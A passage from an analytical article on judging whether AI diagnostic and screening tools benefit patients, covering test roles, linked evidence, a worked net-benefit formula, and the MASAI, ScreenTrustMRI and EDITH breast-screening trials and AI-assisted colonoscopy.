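| 1. The tool is more accurate than the existing pathway in the intended patients | Comparison of both in the same patients | Researchers tested the tool alone, or in sicker patients |
| 2. Its output changes decisions | Randomised trial that records what clinicians did | Clinicians keep to the test or habit they trust |
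| 3. Treatment works in the patients whose care changes | Treatment trial that includes such patients | The extra cases are milder than those in the trials |
| 4. Harms to false positives and missed cases are smaller than the gain | Follow-up of work-up complications, and of untreated patients who tested negative | Nobody followed the patients who tested negative |
| 5. Nothing else in care gets worse | Evaluation in a working health service | Delays, workload and patients' reactions go unmeasured |

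### The role of the test

A new test with a sensitivity of 70% may be no improvement if existing tests already find 70% of cases. *Systematic reviews and meta-analyses addressing comparative test accuracy questions* uses this example to criticise the habit of evaluating each test alone, which has produced a long list of promising tests for many diseases but little idea of which is best. Bossuyt, Irwig and colleagues (2006), in *Comparative accuracy*, proposed comparing the whole pathway with and without the new test. The comparison depends on which of three roles the test will have.

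A replacement test takes the place of an existing one, as when a blood test for tuberculosis replaces the skin test. A triage test comes before the existing test, and only patients with a particular triage result go on to the existing test. The Ottawa ankle rules, for example, are a short set of checks for people with an injured ankle, and those who test negative don't need an X-ray. An add-on test comes after the existing tests, often for only some patients. For example, doctors staging a cancer may order a PET scan only if ultrasound and CT have found no distant spread.

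| Role | Possible AI tool | Accuracy figures that matter | Patients who must have the reference standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replacement | Software takes over from one of two radiologists | Differences in sensitivity and specificity from the existing pathway | Those positive on either test |
| Triage | Software clears some X-rays so that no radiologist reads them | Cases missed that the existing test would have found, and patients spared that test | Those negative on the triage test but positive on the existing one |
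| Add-on | Software rereads scans that radiologists passed as normal | Extra true positives and extra false positives | Those negative on the existing test but positive on the new one |

The reference standard in the last column is the best available way to establish who has the disease, such as a biopsy. Investigators can often give it to fewer patients once they know the tool's role. In one study that Bossuyt and colleagues describe, women had both a conventional cervical smear and a test for human papillomavirus on a self-collected swab. Only women who tested positive on at least one had a colposcopy, a close examination of the cervix. The investigators couldn't calculate either test's sensitivity, because they didn't know how many women with two negative results had disease. They could still work out which test found more cases and which gave more false positives.

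A triage test can be worth having even if it is less accurate than the test it precedes, because its purpose is to spare patients something invasive, slow or expensive. High specificity does not make up for missing many patients whose disease the existing test would have found. Some add-on tests are instead meant to remove false positives. For example, when general practitioners ask two screening questions for depression and then ask whether the patient wants help, specificity improves and sensitivity stays the same.

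Some AI tools have more than one role. In MASAI, the software both sorted the mammograms and assisted the radiologists, so its standalone accuracy would have been a poor guide to the accuracy of the screening programme. The trial avoided this problem by comparing complete reading procedures.

Standalone accuracy figures can be especially uninformative for an add-on tool. Suppose a radiologist finds 70% of cancers, and software that finds 80% on its own then rereads every mammogram the radiologist passed as normal. If the software finds 80% of the cancers the radiologist missed, the two together find 94%. If it finds the same cancers as the radiologist plus another 10%, they find 80%. If it finds every cancer the radiologist missed, they find 100%. Only a study that tests both on the same mammograms can establish which is true. Shinkins, Yang and colleagues (2017), in *Evidence synthesis to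 inform model-based cost-effectiveness evaluations of diagnostic tests*, reviewed 22 assessments for the UK's health research funder and found that most of those that combined several tests had not accounted for this kind of dependence between tests.

Even studies designed to compare tests often leave out details that readers need. Vali, Yang and colleagues (2020) examined 100 such studies in *Reporting of test comparisons in diagnostic accuracy studies*. In 36, the investigators had not stated the comparison as an aim. In 40 of the 59 studies where blinding mattered, readers could not tell whether the people interpreting one test already knew the result of the other. A radiologist who has seen the software's score may be influenced by it, which would make the two tests look more alike than they are.

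The comparison must also use the intended patients. Bossuyt and colleagues say that investigators should evaluate a triage test at the start of the pathway and an add-on test in patients who have already been through it. *Evaluating diagnostic strategies for early detection of cancer* attributes the failure of most promising tests to inadequate performance in real-world populations where the disease is rare, such as general practice. Rarity lowers the predictive value, as the mammography figures showed, but sensitivity and specificity can change too, because patients in general practice and in hospital differ in disease severity. Seven of the tests in Shinkins and colleagues' sample were potentially suitable for general practice, but the assessors found little evidence of accuracy in that setting for most of them.

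### Whether decisions change

A faster or more accurate result does not help patients if clinicians wait for another one. Ferrante di Ruffano and colleagues describe a trial of a genetic test on nasal swabs, which can distinguish viral from bacterial chest infections sooner than conventional analysis. Treatment started no earlier, because physicians would not rely on the new test alone and waited for the slower bacterial results. Staub and colleagues cite a trial in which the Canadian CT Head Rule, a checklist for deciding which patients with head injuries need a scan, did not reduce scanning in Canadian emergency departments.

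MSAC's *Guidelines for preparing* (2024) therefore advise assessors to look for changed decisions before they examine the effects of treatment. Assessors may not need a study to show such a change, for instance where earlier diagnosis of a serious disease is very likely to lead to earlier treatment. MSAC is stricter about tests that doctors repeat over time, because these often have no agreed threshold for action, and a worrying value may lead only to more tests. Many AI risk alerts are such tests. MSAC also warns against assuming that clinicians will follow the rules of a trial. A trial may require doctors to stop a drug when a scan shows that it has failed, but doctors in ordinary practice may continue it if the patient has few alternatives.

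The direction in which patients change risk group also matters. If current practice is to treat everyone, a new risk score can alter care only by identifying people who don't need treatment, however many others it moves into a higher risk group. An average over all patients would not show this, so MSAC suggests presenting results separately for each group. Payment systems, local availability of treatment and patients' expectations also influence decisions, and evidence from a specialist hospital may not apply in general practice.

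### Adding treatment and avoiding it

Staub and colleagues describe two common ways a more accurate test might improve health. It can lead to treatment for patients existing tests would have missed, or spare patients they would have wrongly flagged from unnecessary treatment. The two cases require different evidence.

When a new test leads to more people being treated, patients benefit overall only if the extra true positives gain more than the extra false positives lose. Assessors can rarely find a treatment trial in exactly the extra cases that the new test detects, so they extrapolate from trials in patients found by existing tests. Staub, Lord and colleagues, in *Judging when improved test accuracy will lead to improved treatment outcomes*, identify two assumptions behind this extrapolation. The first is that the treatment's relative effect is similar in the extra cases, so that a drug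 that halves the risk of death in known cases also halves it in the new ones. Trials showing a similar relative effect in mild and severe disease would support this. The second is that the extra cases have a high enough risk without treatment to justify the treatment's harms. Evidence for this comes from following patients grouped by their test results.

Their example is pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs. CT angiography detects milder disease than the older ventilation-perfusion scan, so the additional patients it identifies may benefit less from treatment but still face its side effects.

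Breast MRI has been tested more directly. It leads some women to have more extensive surgery. A systematic review that Staub and colleagues cite found that some of these women had the surgery because of false findings, though the more extensive surgery might control the cancer better in the others. In COMICE, a later randomised trial, investigators added MRI to the usual imaging and found no reduction in repeat operations. That result counts against one expected benefit but does not establish whether MRI affected recurrence or survival.

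When a test is used to spare patients treatment, those it correctly clears avoid the side effects, which assessors can usually estimate from existing studies. Information about the patients it wrongly clears is harder to find, because it requires following people who tested negative and went untreated, and doctors may have had no reason to keep track of them.

Staub and colleagues illustrate this with a rapid clotting test that anaesthetists can use during surgery to decide whether a bleeding patient needs plasma. The researchers expected few serious consequences from false negatives, because a patient who was plainly bleeding abnormally would still receive blood products. They still started a randomised trial to check whether the test reduced transfusions. An AI tool that clears scans without a radiologist may have no such safeguard, because nobody would have reason to look again for a missed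 tumour until it caused symptoms.

Patients correctly cleared of one disease may still have another. A breathless patient without heart failure, for example, still needs a diagnosis. Merlin and colleagues point out that assessors can't realistically review every treatment such patients might later receive. In their sample, three of the seven evaluations of tests meant to rule out a disease reported difficulties with linked evidence. The problem is smaller in screening, where most people who test negative are healthy and need nothing further.

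A new tool often moves some patients from treatment to no treatment and others in the opposite direction. MSAC asks assessors to describe how these discordant cases differ from patients whose care stays the same. Evidence on everyone who currently receives a treatment may not apply to the discordant cases.

### Changes elsewhere in care

Most arguments for a new tool leave out its effects on the rest of the service. The UK National Screening Committee (UK NSC) advises ministers and the NHS on screening programmes. It warns people proposing new tests that introducing one is "not simply a technical 'swap'" and can have wide-ranging consequences for NHS services and the people they invite to screening (UK NSC, 2026).

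Some of these consequences come from inconclusive results. Ferrante di Ruffano and colleagues describe a trial in patients with acute chest pain that compared an exercise electrocardiogram with an ultrasound of the heart under stress. The electrocardiogram gave more inconclusive results, partly because some patients were unsuited to it, and more of the patients who had it went on to have coronary angiography, an invasive examination of the heart's arteries. A two-by-two table has no cell for an inconclusive result. Evaluators whose accuracy figures leave out scans that an AI tool could not process would miss the same kind of consequence.

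The test itself can also do harm. MSAC lets assessors omit a separate study of a test's direct physical risks if it uses the same method as the old test in the same proportion of patients. Software that reads images the hospital already takes would usually qualify. The exemption no longer applies if the software makes scanning so cheap or convenient that doctors order more scans. Assessors must also consider what happens after the test, because different treatments have different side effects.

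When strong evidence supports a change to screening but some gaps remain, the UK NSC may test the change in a live NHS setting. Its *In-service evaluation in screening programmes* (2025) restricts such tests to gaps that cannot reasonably be filled any other way. These evaluations can measure workload and delays that do not arise in an accuracy study.

Assessors of tests often fail to specify which effects to look for. Dinnes, Davenport and colleagues (2025), in *Methodological review reveals essential gaps and inconsistencies in clinical claims*, examined 50 questions from 45 published assessments. The assessors nearly always described where the test would sit in the pathway, but the reviewers could easily identify how it was supposed to help in only 28 of the 50. In 54%, at least one way the test might affect patients had no matching outcome, most often a change in timing or in clinicians'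 confidence. The reviewers also found effects that their earlier framework had omitted, including those on people other than the patient and on the organisation of care.

### Putting numbers on the argument

A short formula combines the first four premises:

$$\text{Net bad outcomes averted} = N \times a \times \left[\,p \times \Delta\text{sens} \times \text{ARR} - (1-p) \times \Delta\text{FPR} \times h\,\right]$$

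The values below describe an invented AI tool for a screening programme.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| N | People tested | 10,000 |
| a | Share of the extra positive results that clinicians act on | 60% |
| p | Share of people tested who have the disease | 2% |
| Δsens | Rise in sensitivity over the existing pathway | 10 points (70% to 80%) |
| ARR | Absolute risk reduction: how much treatment lowers the chance of the bad outcome in an extra case | 10 points |
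| ΔFPR | Rise in the false-positive rate, which is one minus specificity | 1 point (5% to 6%) |
| h | Chance that further tests cause an equally bad outcome in someone without the disease | 1% |

Of the 10,000 people, 200 have the disease, and the tool finds 160 of them instead of 140. The other 9,800 are healthy, and false alarms among them rise from 490 to 588. The next table shows the outcomes of these extra results, first assuming that the 20 extra cases benefit from treatment as much as the cases already found, and then assuming that they benefit a quarter as much.

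| | Full benefit | Quarter of the benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Extra true positives | 20 | 20 |
| Extra true positives acted on | 12 | 12 |
| Bad outcomes averted | 1.20 | 0.30 |
| Extra false positives | 98 | 98 |
| Extra false positives acted on | 58.8 | 58.8 |
| Bad outcomes caused | 0.59 | 0.59 |
| Net bad outcomes averted | 0.61 | −0.29 |

The tool averts about 0.6 bad outcomes per 10,000 people in one case and causes about 0.3 in the other. No accuracy study, however large, could distinguish the two cases, because the tool has the same sensitivity and false-positive rate in both.

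The extra cases can gain only a quarter as much as the existing ones even if treatment has the same relative effect in both groups. Absolute risk reduction is the risk without treatment multiplied by the relative reduction. Suppose treatment always halves the risk of a bad outcome. If that risk is 20% without treatment in the cases already found, treatment lowers it by 10 percentage points. If the extra cases are milder and their risk is only 5%, treatment lowers it by 2.5 points. Both of Staub and colleagues' assumptions therefore matter, and a trial showing the same relative effect in every patient would support only one of them. The tool does more good than harm only if treatment lowers the risk in the extra cases by more than 4.9 points, about half the reduction in the existing cases.

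The result depends just as heavily on the other inputs. In the full-benefit case, the benefit is about twice the harm, so halving the prevalence to 1%, doubling the rise in false positives, or doubling the risk of the work-up would each reduce the net gain to almost nothing. A tool that helps people at high risk could therefore harm a general population, even with the same sensitivity and specificity.

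As long as clinicians act equally often on correct and incorrect results, the share they act on multiplies the whole bracket, so it can shrink the benefit but can't turn it into harm. If the tool does more harm than good, patients are better off when clinicians ignore it. But if clinicians follow 60% of the extra false alarms and only 30% of the extra correct results, the gain falls to about 0.01. That pattern is plausible when the extra cases a tool finds are subtle ones that clinicians had overlooked and may still doubt when the software points them out.

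The formula also covers Staub and colleagues' second scenario. Suppose a different tool lowers both the false-positive rate and sensitivity by 2 points, with everything else as in the full-benefit case. It would miss 4 more cases and wrongly flag 196 fewer healthy people. Because clinicians act on 60% of flags, the missed cases would add 0.24 bad outcomes and the avoided tests would prevent 1.18, a net reduction of about 0.9. The result depends on h, so an evaluator who overestimated the danger of further tests could wrongly conclude that avoiding them justified the missed cases.

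Choosing h is difficult because the formula counts only one kind of bad outcome. If that outcome is death, h is the chance that the work-up kills a healthy person, and needless biopsies and weeks of anxiety are left out. To include them, the evaluator has to decide how many are equivalent to one death. Decision curves, which plot net benefit across thresholds, require the same kind of judgement. Overdiagnosis raises a similar problem for the absolute risk reduction. In another article for the public, the UK NSC notes that screening inevitably identifies some people who would never have become ill. Their absolute risk reduction is zero at best, and any side effect of treatment makes it negative, but they still count as true positives and raise the tool's sensitivity.

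A tool with higher sensitivity can still miss patients whom the existing pathway would have found. The hypothetical tool finds 20 more cases overall, but it might do so by finding 40 that the pathway missed and missing 20 that the pathway found. If the 40 are mild cases with a risk reduction of 2.5 percentage points, and the 20 are severe cases with a reduction of 10 points, patients lose twice as much from the missed cases as they gain from the new ones, even before counting false alarms. Comparing sensitivities from two separate studies can't reveal this problem, but a study that uses both tests in the same patients can.

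The formula has no term for the fifth premise, which applies to all 10,000 people tested, although only 12 of them can benefit. If the extra work-ups slightly delayed everyone's care, an added risk of about 1 in 16,000 per person would cancel the whole gain. No realistic study could measure a risk that small, so evaluators have to rule it out by other means, such as checking that waiting times and staffing haven't changed.

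### Where the evidence runs short

Assessors usually have far better evidence for the accuracy terms than for the other terms. Shinkins and colleagues reviewed 22 UK assessments, all of which pooled accuracy studies because that was a condition for inclusion. Half included a systematic search for patient outcomes, a category that also covered changed decisions and costs. Fifteen contained at least some data of this kind, but only three had enough to pool.

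In the Australian sample, assessors reported difficulties with the method in a quarter of the evaluations. The most common was an imperfect reference standard, which makes even the accuracy figures uncertain. Another arose when the new test was more accurate than the old one and would identify additional patients, but nobody had tested the treatment on patients of that kind. Of 15 evaluations of tests with high sensitivity and specificity, a third reported difficulties with linked evidence.

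Merlin and colleagues conclude from this that a randomised trial is most necessary when the new test is more accurate than the old one. If the new test is only as accurate and finds the same patients, existing treatment trials still apply, and the assessor mainly has to check whether it is safe and how doctors will use it. If it is less accurate, it adds errors of a familiar kind, which the assessor can weigh against any gain in safety or convenience. A more accurate test identifies patients the old test missed, and their prognosis and response to treatment may be unknown. Lord, Irwig and Simes used similar reasoning in 2006 to set a rule for when to run trials. Developers generally present higher sensitivity as the main reason to adopt an AI tool, but higher sensitivity also makes the existing treatment evidence harder to apply.

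Assessment bodies differ in how they link evidence of accuracy to patient benefit. Ferrante di Ruffano, Harris and colleagues (2023), in *Health technology assessment of diagnostic tests*, compared the methods guides of seven of them. Some guides recommend a written chain of argument, and others recommend a formal model like the one above, usually with many more terms. All seven prefer studies that follow patients from test to outcome where these exist, but none explains what an assessor should do when such a study disagrees with the linked estimate.

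## Do the extra cases a more sensitive tool finds benefit from being found?

Treatment has to work in the patients whose care changes, and this is hardest to show for a screening tool. Screening programmes examine people who feel well, so the extra cases a more sensitive tool finds are ones that existing screening misses and that haven't yet caused symptoms. According to Sánchez, the evidence that AI helps clinicians is strongest in breast screening and colonoscopy, where investigators have run randomised trials. In both, AI support increases the number of cases found, but it is much less certain whether finding those extra cases helps people live longer or feel better.

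### Disease spectrum, lead time and overdiagnosis

A diagnosis such as breast cancer covers both tumours that spread within months and tumours that would cause no trouble for decades. The disease spectrum is the range of severity and type among the people a test identifies as having the disease. A more sensitive test usually shifts it towards the mild end, partly because older tests already catch the obvious cases. Slow-growing tumours also spend longer visible on a scan without causing symptoms. If fast tumours spend six months in that state and slow ones spend four years, and equal numbers of each arise every year, a single round of screening will encounter eight slow tumours for every fast one.

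Lead time is the time between a test finding a disease and the point at which doctors would otherwise have diagnosed it. For example, a woman might have a tumour that would be diagnosed when it causes a lump at 62 and would kill her at 66. If screening finds the tumour at 59 and treatment makes no difference, she still dies at 66, but she survives seven years after diagnosis instead of four. Earlier detection therefore improves survival measured from diagnosis even when nobody lives longer. Comparing deaths between randomised groups avoids this problem because investigators count from the day of randomisation.

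Overdiagnosis is the detection of a real disease that would never have harmed the patient. A cancer, for example, might have stopped growing, or grown so slowly that the patient died of something else first. Doctors can't tell which of their patients are overdiagnosed, because almost everyone with a diagnosis receives treatment. Researchers can only detect overdiagnosis by comparing groups. If a group with more intensive screening has extra cancers at first, some may be early diagnoses of cancers that would have been found later anyway. Any excess that remains after the other group has had years to catch up is overdiagnosis.

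Suppose a new tool finds 100 extra cancers. That count doesn't show whether patients benefit, which depends on what would have happened without the tool. If 20 of the cancers would have become incurable before anyone else found them, the tool might save up to 20 lives. If all 100 would have been found at the next screening round, still curable, the tool saves no lives and the women just start treatment sooner. If 60 would never have caused symptoms, 60 women have surgery, and perhaps radiotherapy, that can only harm them.

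### What interval cancers add

Measuring interval cancers avoids part of this problem. They are mostly found because a woman notices a symptom, so an overdiagnosed cancer will rarely become an interval cancer. To reduce interval cancers much, a tool has to find tumours that would otherwise have surfaced before the next screen. These tumours also tend to be more dangerous. *AI-based selection of individuals for supplemental MRI in population-based breast cancer screening* (Salim, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reports that interval cancers make up around 30% of cancers in screened women and notes their aggressive biology and relatively poor prognosis.

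Better reading of mammograms could prevent only some interval cancers. In *Can artificial intelligence reduce the interval cancer rate in mammography screening?*, Lång, Hofvind and colleagues (2021) classified the last screening mammograms of 429 women with interval cancers as true negatives, minimal signs or false negatives. In *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI*, Subelack, Morant and colleagues (2025) found that for 82 of 119 interval cancers (69%) in a Swiss programme, radiologists could see no sign of cancer on the earlier mammogram, even in retrospect. Software that only matched a very careful radiologist could have caught at most the other 37.

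Updating the software doesn't necessarily help it detect more interval cancers. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compares two versions of the same mammogram reader. The newer version gave its highest risk score to 93.5% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening, up from 87.1%. The share of interval cancers given that score stayed at about 45%. An update like this raises the tool's measured accuracy mainly by making it agree more often with radiologists about cancers they had already found.

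Even a clear fall in interval cancers would not show that fewer women die. If a woman's cancer has already spread when software finds it, it no longer counts as an interval cancer, but she may die no later than she would have otherwise. As treatment improves, finding a tumour a year earlier may matter less. The interval-cancer rate also leaves out women treated for harmless tumours.

The number of advanced cancers is a closer proxy for mortality than the number of all cancers found, because advanced cancers are the most likely to kill. The ASCO Post's *Annual Galleri Screening Reduced Stage IV Cancer Diagnoses but Missed Primary Endpoint* describes the NHS-Galleri trial of an annual blood test for many types of cancer. The trial found a 14% reduction in stage IV diagnoses and a 19% increase in diagnoses at stages I to III, but the reduction in stages III and IV combined was not statistically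 significant. If the trial had reported only the number of cancers found, the test would have looked like a clear success.

### MASAI

MASAI, the Swedish trial of AI-supported mammography, measured both detection and interval cancers. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) describes how the reading worked. The software scored each mammogram from 1 to 10. One radiologist, instead of the usual two, read those with scores up to 9, and two read those with a score of 10, about 7% of the total. Radiologists in the AI group could see the risk score from the start, but switched on the marks around suspicious areas only after reading the images themselves. They also made the final decision, and recalled only 39% of the women whose scores were in roughly the top 1%.

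This procedure cut the number of readings by 44%, and the trial's main purpose was to check that fewer readings did not lead to more missed cancers. The investigators therefore chose a non-inferiority design. They would accept AI-supported reading if the results could rule out an interval-cancer rate more than 20% above the standard one, and they calculated that this would take 100,000 women. Gommers and colleagues reported a ratio of 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18), the 12% reduction that news coverage emphasised. The upper limit is just inside the margin of 1.20, so the trial met its aim. But the interval also includes 1, and the results are compatible with anything from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more. Interval cancers occurred in about 82 women with AI-supported reading and 93 with standard reading.

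Sensitivity was significantly higher in the AI group (80.5% against 73.8%, P = 0.031), and the difference held across ages and levels of breast density. This is weaker evidence of benefit than it looks, because sensitivity counts interval cancers as misses, so each extra cancer found at screening raises it, even if that cancer is overdiagnosed. If the AI group had had 93 interval cancers, as the comparison group did, its sensitivity would still have been 338 out of 431, or 78.4%. About 70% of the gain therefore comes from the higher detection count. The rest comes from the fall in interval cancers, which could be due to chance.

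The types of cancer are more informative. Hernström and colleagues reported the types found at screening, and Gommers and colleagues reported the types of interval cancers. Added together, their counts include nearly all the cancers diagnosed in each group during one screening round and the two years or so after it. In situ cancers have not grown beyond the ducts or lobules where they began. Among invasive cancers, the luminal A subtype usually grows slowly, and the other subtypes have a poorer prognosis.

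| | Found at screening (AI / standard) | Interval cancers (AI / standard) | Total (AI / standard) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In situ | 68 / 45 | 7 / 4 | 75 / 49 | +26 |
| Invasive, luminal A or unclassified | 172 / 140 | 32 / 30 | 204 / 170 | +34 |
| Invasive, other subtypes | 98 / 77 | 43 / 59 | 141 / 136 | +5 |
| All | 338 / 262 | 82 / 93 | 420 / 355 | +65 |

The two groups were almost the same size, and randomisation should have given them about the same number of cancers at the start. Yet 65 more women received a diagnosis in the AI group, 18% more than in the other group (rough 95% confidence interval 2% to 36%). Screening found 76 more cancers in the AI group, but that group had only 11 fewer interval cancers afterwards.

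In the more dangerous subtypes, radiologists with AI found 21 more cancers at screening, and 16 fewer surfaced later. About the same number of cancers were diagnosed, but more of them early, which is the result to hope for, although the drop from 59 to 43 in later cancers could be chance. In the other two rows, radiologists with AI found 55 more in situ and slow-growing cancers at screening, but the number that surfaced later did not fall. Some or all of these extra cancers may be ones that the next round would have found, in which case the women were diagnosed at most about two years earlier. Others may be overdiagnosed. One round of screening can't distinguish early diagnosis from overdiagnosis, but a later round could, because the standard group's total should catch up if the extra cancers were early diagnoses.

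Most of the extra invasive cancers were small and had not reached the lymph nodes. There were 58 more tumours of 20 mm or less, and 46 more invasive cancers without lymph-node spread. These features can't distinguish benefit from overdiagnosis, because a harmless cancer is also likely to be small and confined to the breast. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a 2026 position paper by an expert panel, nevertheless takes them as a sign of benefit. Tumour grade, which reflects how abnormal the cells look under a microscope, gives some reason to doubt this. Of the 53 extra invasive cancers, 33 were grade I, the least aggressive kind and the only grade with a statistically significant increase.

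Other findings suggest a benefit. Radiologists using AI found 16 triple-negative cancers, a fast-growing type with fewer drug options, compared with 6 without it. Of the extra in situ cancers of the ducts, 12 were high-grade, 9 were intermediate and none were low-grade. Hernström and colleagues accept that the intermediate ones could add to overdiagnosis, but consider the number small. High-grade in situ cancers often become invasive, so finding them early probably helps some women.

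Percentages by stage can give a false impression of progress, because finding more early cancers lowers the share that are late-stage even if their number stays the same. At screening, 29% of the cancers in the standard group (76 cancers) were stage 2 or higher, against 22% in the AI group (73 cancers). Almost all of that difference comes from the extra early cancers found in the AI group. A fairer comparison is to count all tumours larger than 20 mm, whether found at screening or afterwards, because small harmless tumours can't affect that number. There were 82 in the AI group and 96 in the standard group, which is 15% fewer, but a rough confidence interval runs from 37% fewer to 14% more.

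The results may also depend on the people who used the software. The increase in detection was 20% among the first 80,000 women and 29% by the end of the trial. Hernström and colleagues suggest that the radiologists had learned to work with the tool and perhaps to trust it more. All 16 radiologists worked in one region of Sweden, using one make of mammography machine, in a programme that recalls few women by international standards.

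A hospital can rely on MASAI's primary result if it wants AI to save radiologists' time. AJMC quotes Jessie Gommers, lead author of the final analysis, as saying the findings potentially justify using AI to ease workloads. If the hospital wants AI to prevent deaths, it must also infer a benefit from older research. Yao and Chae (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening*, point out that decades of trial data support the claim that mammography screening reduces deaths. Those trials tested whether women benefit from screening at all, not whether they benefit when software finds additional cancers that two radiologists miss.

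Directly measuring the benefit of finding the extra cases would take an enormous trial. Suppose that one in ten of the women with cancer in MASAI's standard group, about 36 women, die of it within ten years, and that AI support prevents one in ten of those deaths. A trial would need about 2,800 deaths among more than 4 million women to have an 80% chance of detecting that effect.

### ScreenTrustMRI

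In the ScreenTrustMRI trial, investigators at the Karolinska University Hospital in Stockholm used an AI tool, AISmartDensity, on mammograms that radiologists had already passed as normal. The tool estimates a woman's underlying risk, how far dense tissue might be hiding a tumour, and whether the image has suspicious signs. *AI pekar ut högriskgrupp för cancer efter normalt mammografisvar* (Gudmundsson, 2026) reports that the tool scored 59,810 women and rated 4,555 of them as high-risk. Of these, 1,315 joined the randomised part of the trial. The trial offered half of them an MRI scan, which is much more sensitive than mammography, and the other half continued with ordinary screening.

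The results appeared in *The Lancet* at the end of November 2026. Hall (2026), in *Can AI Risk Prediction Optimize the Use of Supplemental MRI in Breast*, reports that "early detection failure" occurred in 4.8 per 1,000 women in the MRI group and 26.1 per 1,000 in the other group over 27 months. A failure was any interval cancer, any invasive cancer larger than 15 mm, or any cancer that had reached the lymph nodes. Some comparable trials have used a less demanding endpoint. The British trial reported in *Comparison of supplemental breast cancer imaging techniques* offered extra imaging to women with dense breasts, and its primary outcome was the rate of cancers detected.

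The fivefold difference rests on few events. With about 650 women in each group, the rates correspond to roughly 3 failures with MRI and 17 without. In the interim results, Salim and colleagues reported that MRI found 36 cancers among the 559 women scanned. About a quarter of the tumours measured 17 mm or more, and 3 of the 36 women had cancer in their lymph nodes. At least seven or eight of these women would count as early detection failures if the definition were taken literally. The final total of roughly 3 is too low for that, so the investigators apparently did not count cancers that the extra MRI found.

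If so, part of the fivefold difference comes from how the endpoint is defined. A 17 mm tumour counts as a failure if a mammogram finds it at the next screening round, but not if MRI finds it shortly after the first round. The rule is defensible because MRI found the tumour as early as the trial allowed, and the tumour would probably have been larger by the next round. But counting such cases as failures would bring the MRI group to about 11 failures, against 17 in the comparison group, and a difference that small could easily be due to chance.

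The interval-cancer results do not depend on the size rule. Hall gives a reduction of 19.4 per 1,000, which is about 13 women and accounts for most of the overall difference. This reduction is also partly built into the measure, because a cancer that MRI finds can no longer become an interval cancer, whether or not the earlier diagnosis helps the woman. But it shows that MRI found cancers that would have become apparent within about two years, which a count of detected cancers could not have shown.

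MRI found 36 cancers, but there were about 14 fewer failures, so about 22 women had an early diagnosis that was not matched by a reduction in the endpoint. The next mammogram might have found some of these tumours while they were still small. Others might have gone undetected for years or never caused harm. Five of the 36 women had only in situ cancer, and most of the tumours were of intermediate grade and sensitive to hormones.

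The number of extra cancers found for each interval cancer avoided gives a rough comparison of the trials. It is about 7 in MASAI, about 4 in DENSE (a Dutch trial that offered MRI to women with extremely dense breasts) and about 3 in ScreenTrustMRI. The MASAI figure is very uncertain because the fall in interval cancers there may not be real. By this measure, an extra cancer found in ScreenTrustMRI was more likely than one found in the other two trials to be a tumour that would soon have caused symptoms.

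All the women in both randomised groups of ScreenTrustMRI had high AI scores, so the trial shows what MRI does for women the tool selects, but not whether another way of selecting them would work as well. Indirect evidence favours the tool. Salim and colleagues found 64 cancers per 1,000 MRI scans, against 16.5 in DENSE, and Gudmundsson reports just under 3 failures per 1,000 among women with low scores. The main direct harm was extra investigation. Of the 559 women scanned, 95 had a finding that needed follow-up and 71 had a biopsy, about half of which found no cancer. Only about a third of the women invited agreed to take part, and some of the investigators had developed the tool.

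The Karolinska researchers say longer follow-up is needed to learn whether earlier detection affects deaths. Other MRI research gives reason for caution. *Screening breast MRI may be considered for high-risk women* (2026), an article on the radiology news site AuntMinnie, describes a study of women at high risk of breast cancer in which MRI screening found more early-stage cancers than mammography did, but the rate of advanced cancers was no lower.

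### EDITH

England has begun a much larger trial of AI in mammography. The Cancer Letter's *NHS launches world's largest AI-assisted breast cancer screening trial* (2026) reports that the trial, Early Detection using Information Technology in Health (EDITH), is recruiting. It will involve nearly 700,000 women over three years and cost £10 million, according to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026). The Citizen's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026) reports that researchers will assess mammograms at 30 sites.

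EDITH's stated aim is to learn whether AI tools can help find cancers earlier, which is still a proxy outcome. Its value will depend on what the investigators count. If they count only the cancers found at screening, EDITH will estimate the increase in detection more precisely than MASAI did, but it will be just as unclear whether the extra cases benefit from being found. Counting interval cancers as well would be much more informative. If half the women are in each group and the true rates are the ones MASAI observed, EDITH would have a somewhat better than even chance of showing that the 12% reduction in interval cancers is real. The chance should be higher because English women wait three years between screens, which leaves more time for interval cancers to appear, but this also means that women who join in the trial's third year would need follow-up until its sixth.

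### AI-assisted colonoscopy

In a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the bowel and removes any suspicious growths. Many of these are adenomas, which can turn into cancer over years. Colonoscopy can therefore prevent cancer as well as find it early, so the case for finding more growths seems stronger than the case for finding more cancers in mammography. AI software analyzes the live video and draws a box around anything that looks like a polyp. The usual measure of success is the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

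Computer-aided detection software clearly raises the adenoma detection rate in colonoscopy. *Real-Time Computer-Aided Detection of Colorectal Neoplasia During Colonoscopy* (Hassan, Spadaccini and colleagues, 2023) pooled 21 randomised trials with 18,232 patients. Doctors found an adenoma in 44.0% of patients when they used the software and 35.9% when they did not. With the software, they also removed more growths that could not become cancer, about 0.52 per patient compared with 0.34.

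The main reason to expect that finding more adenomas will prevent cancer is an observational study. *Adenoma Detection Rate and Risk of Colorectal Cancer and Death* (Corley, Jensen and colleagues, 2014) analysed 314,872 colonoscopies by 136 gastroenterologists, whose detection rates ranged from about 7% to 53%. For each additional percentage point in a doctor's detection rate, patients had a 3% lower risk of being diagnosed with colorectal cancer between six months and ten years after the colonoscopy. If the same relationship held for software, a gain of 8 percentage points would lower the risk by about 22%.

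There are good reasons to doubt that raising the detection rate with software lowers cancer risk. Doctors with high detection rates probably differ from their colleagues in other ways. They may withdraw the camera more slowly, wash the bowel more thoroughly and look behind more folds, and these habits would help them find dangerous growths of every kind. Careful technique may therefore cause both the high detection rate and the low cancer risk, and software doesn't supply it, because it can only mark what the camera already shows.

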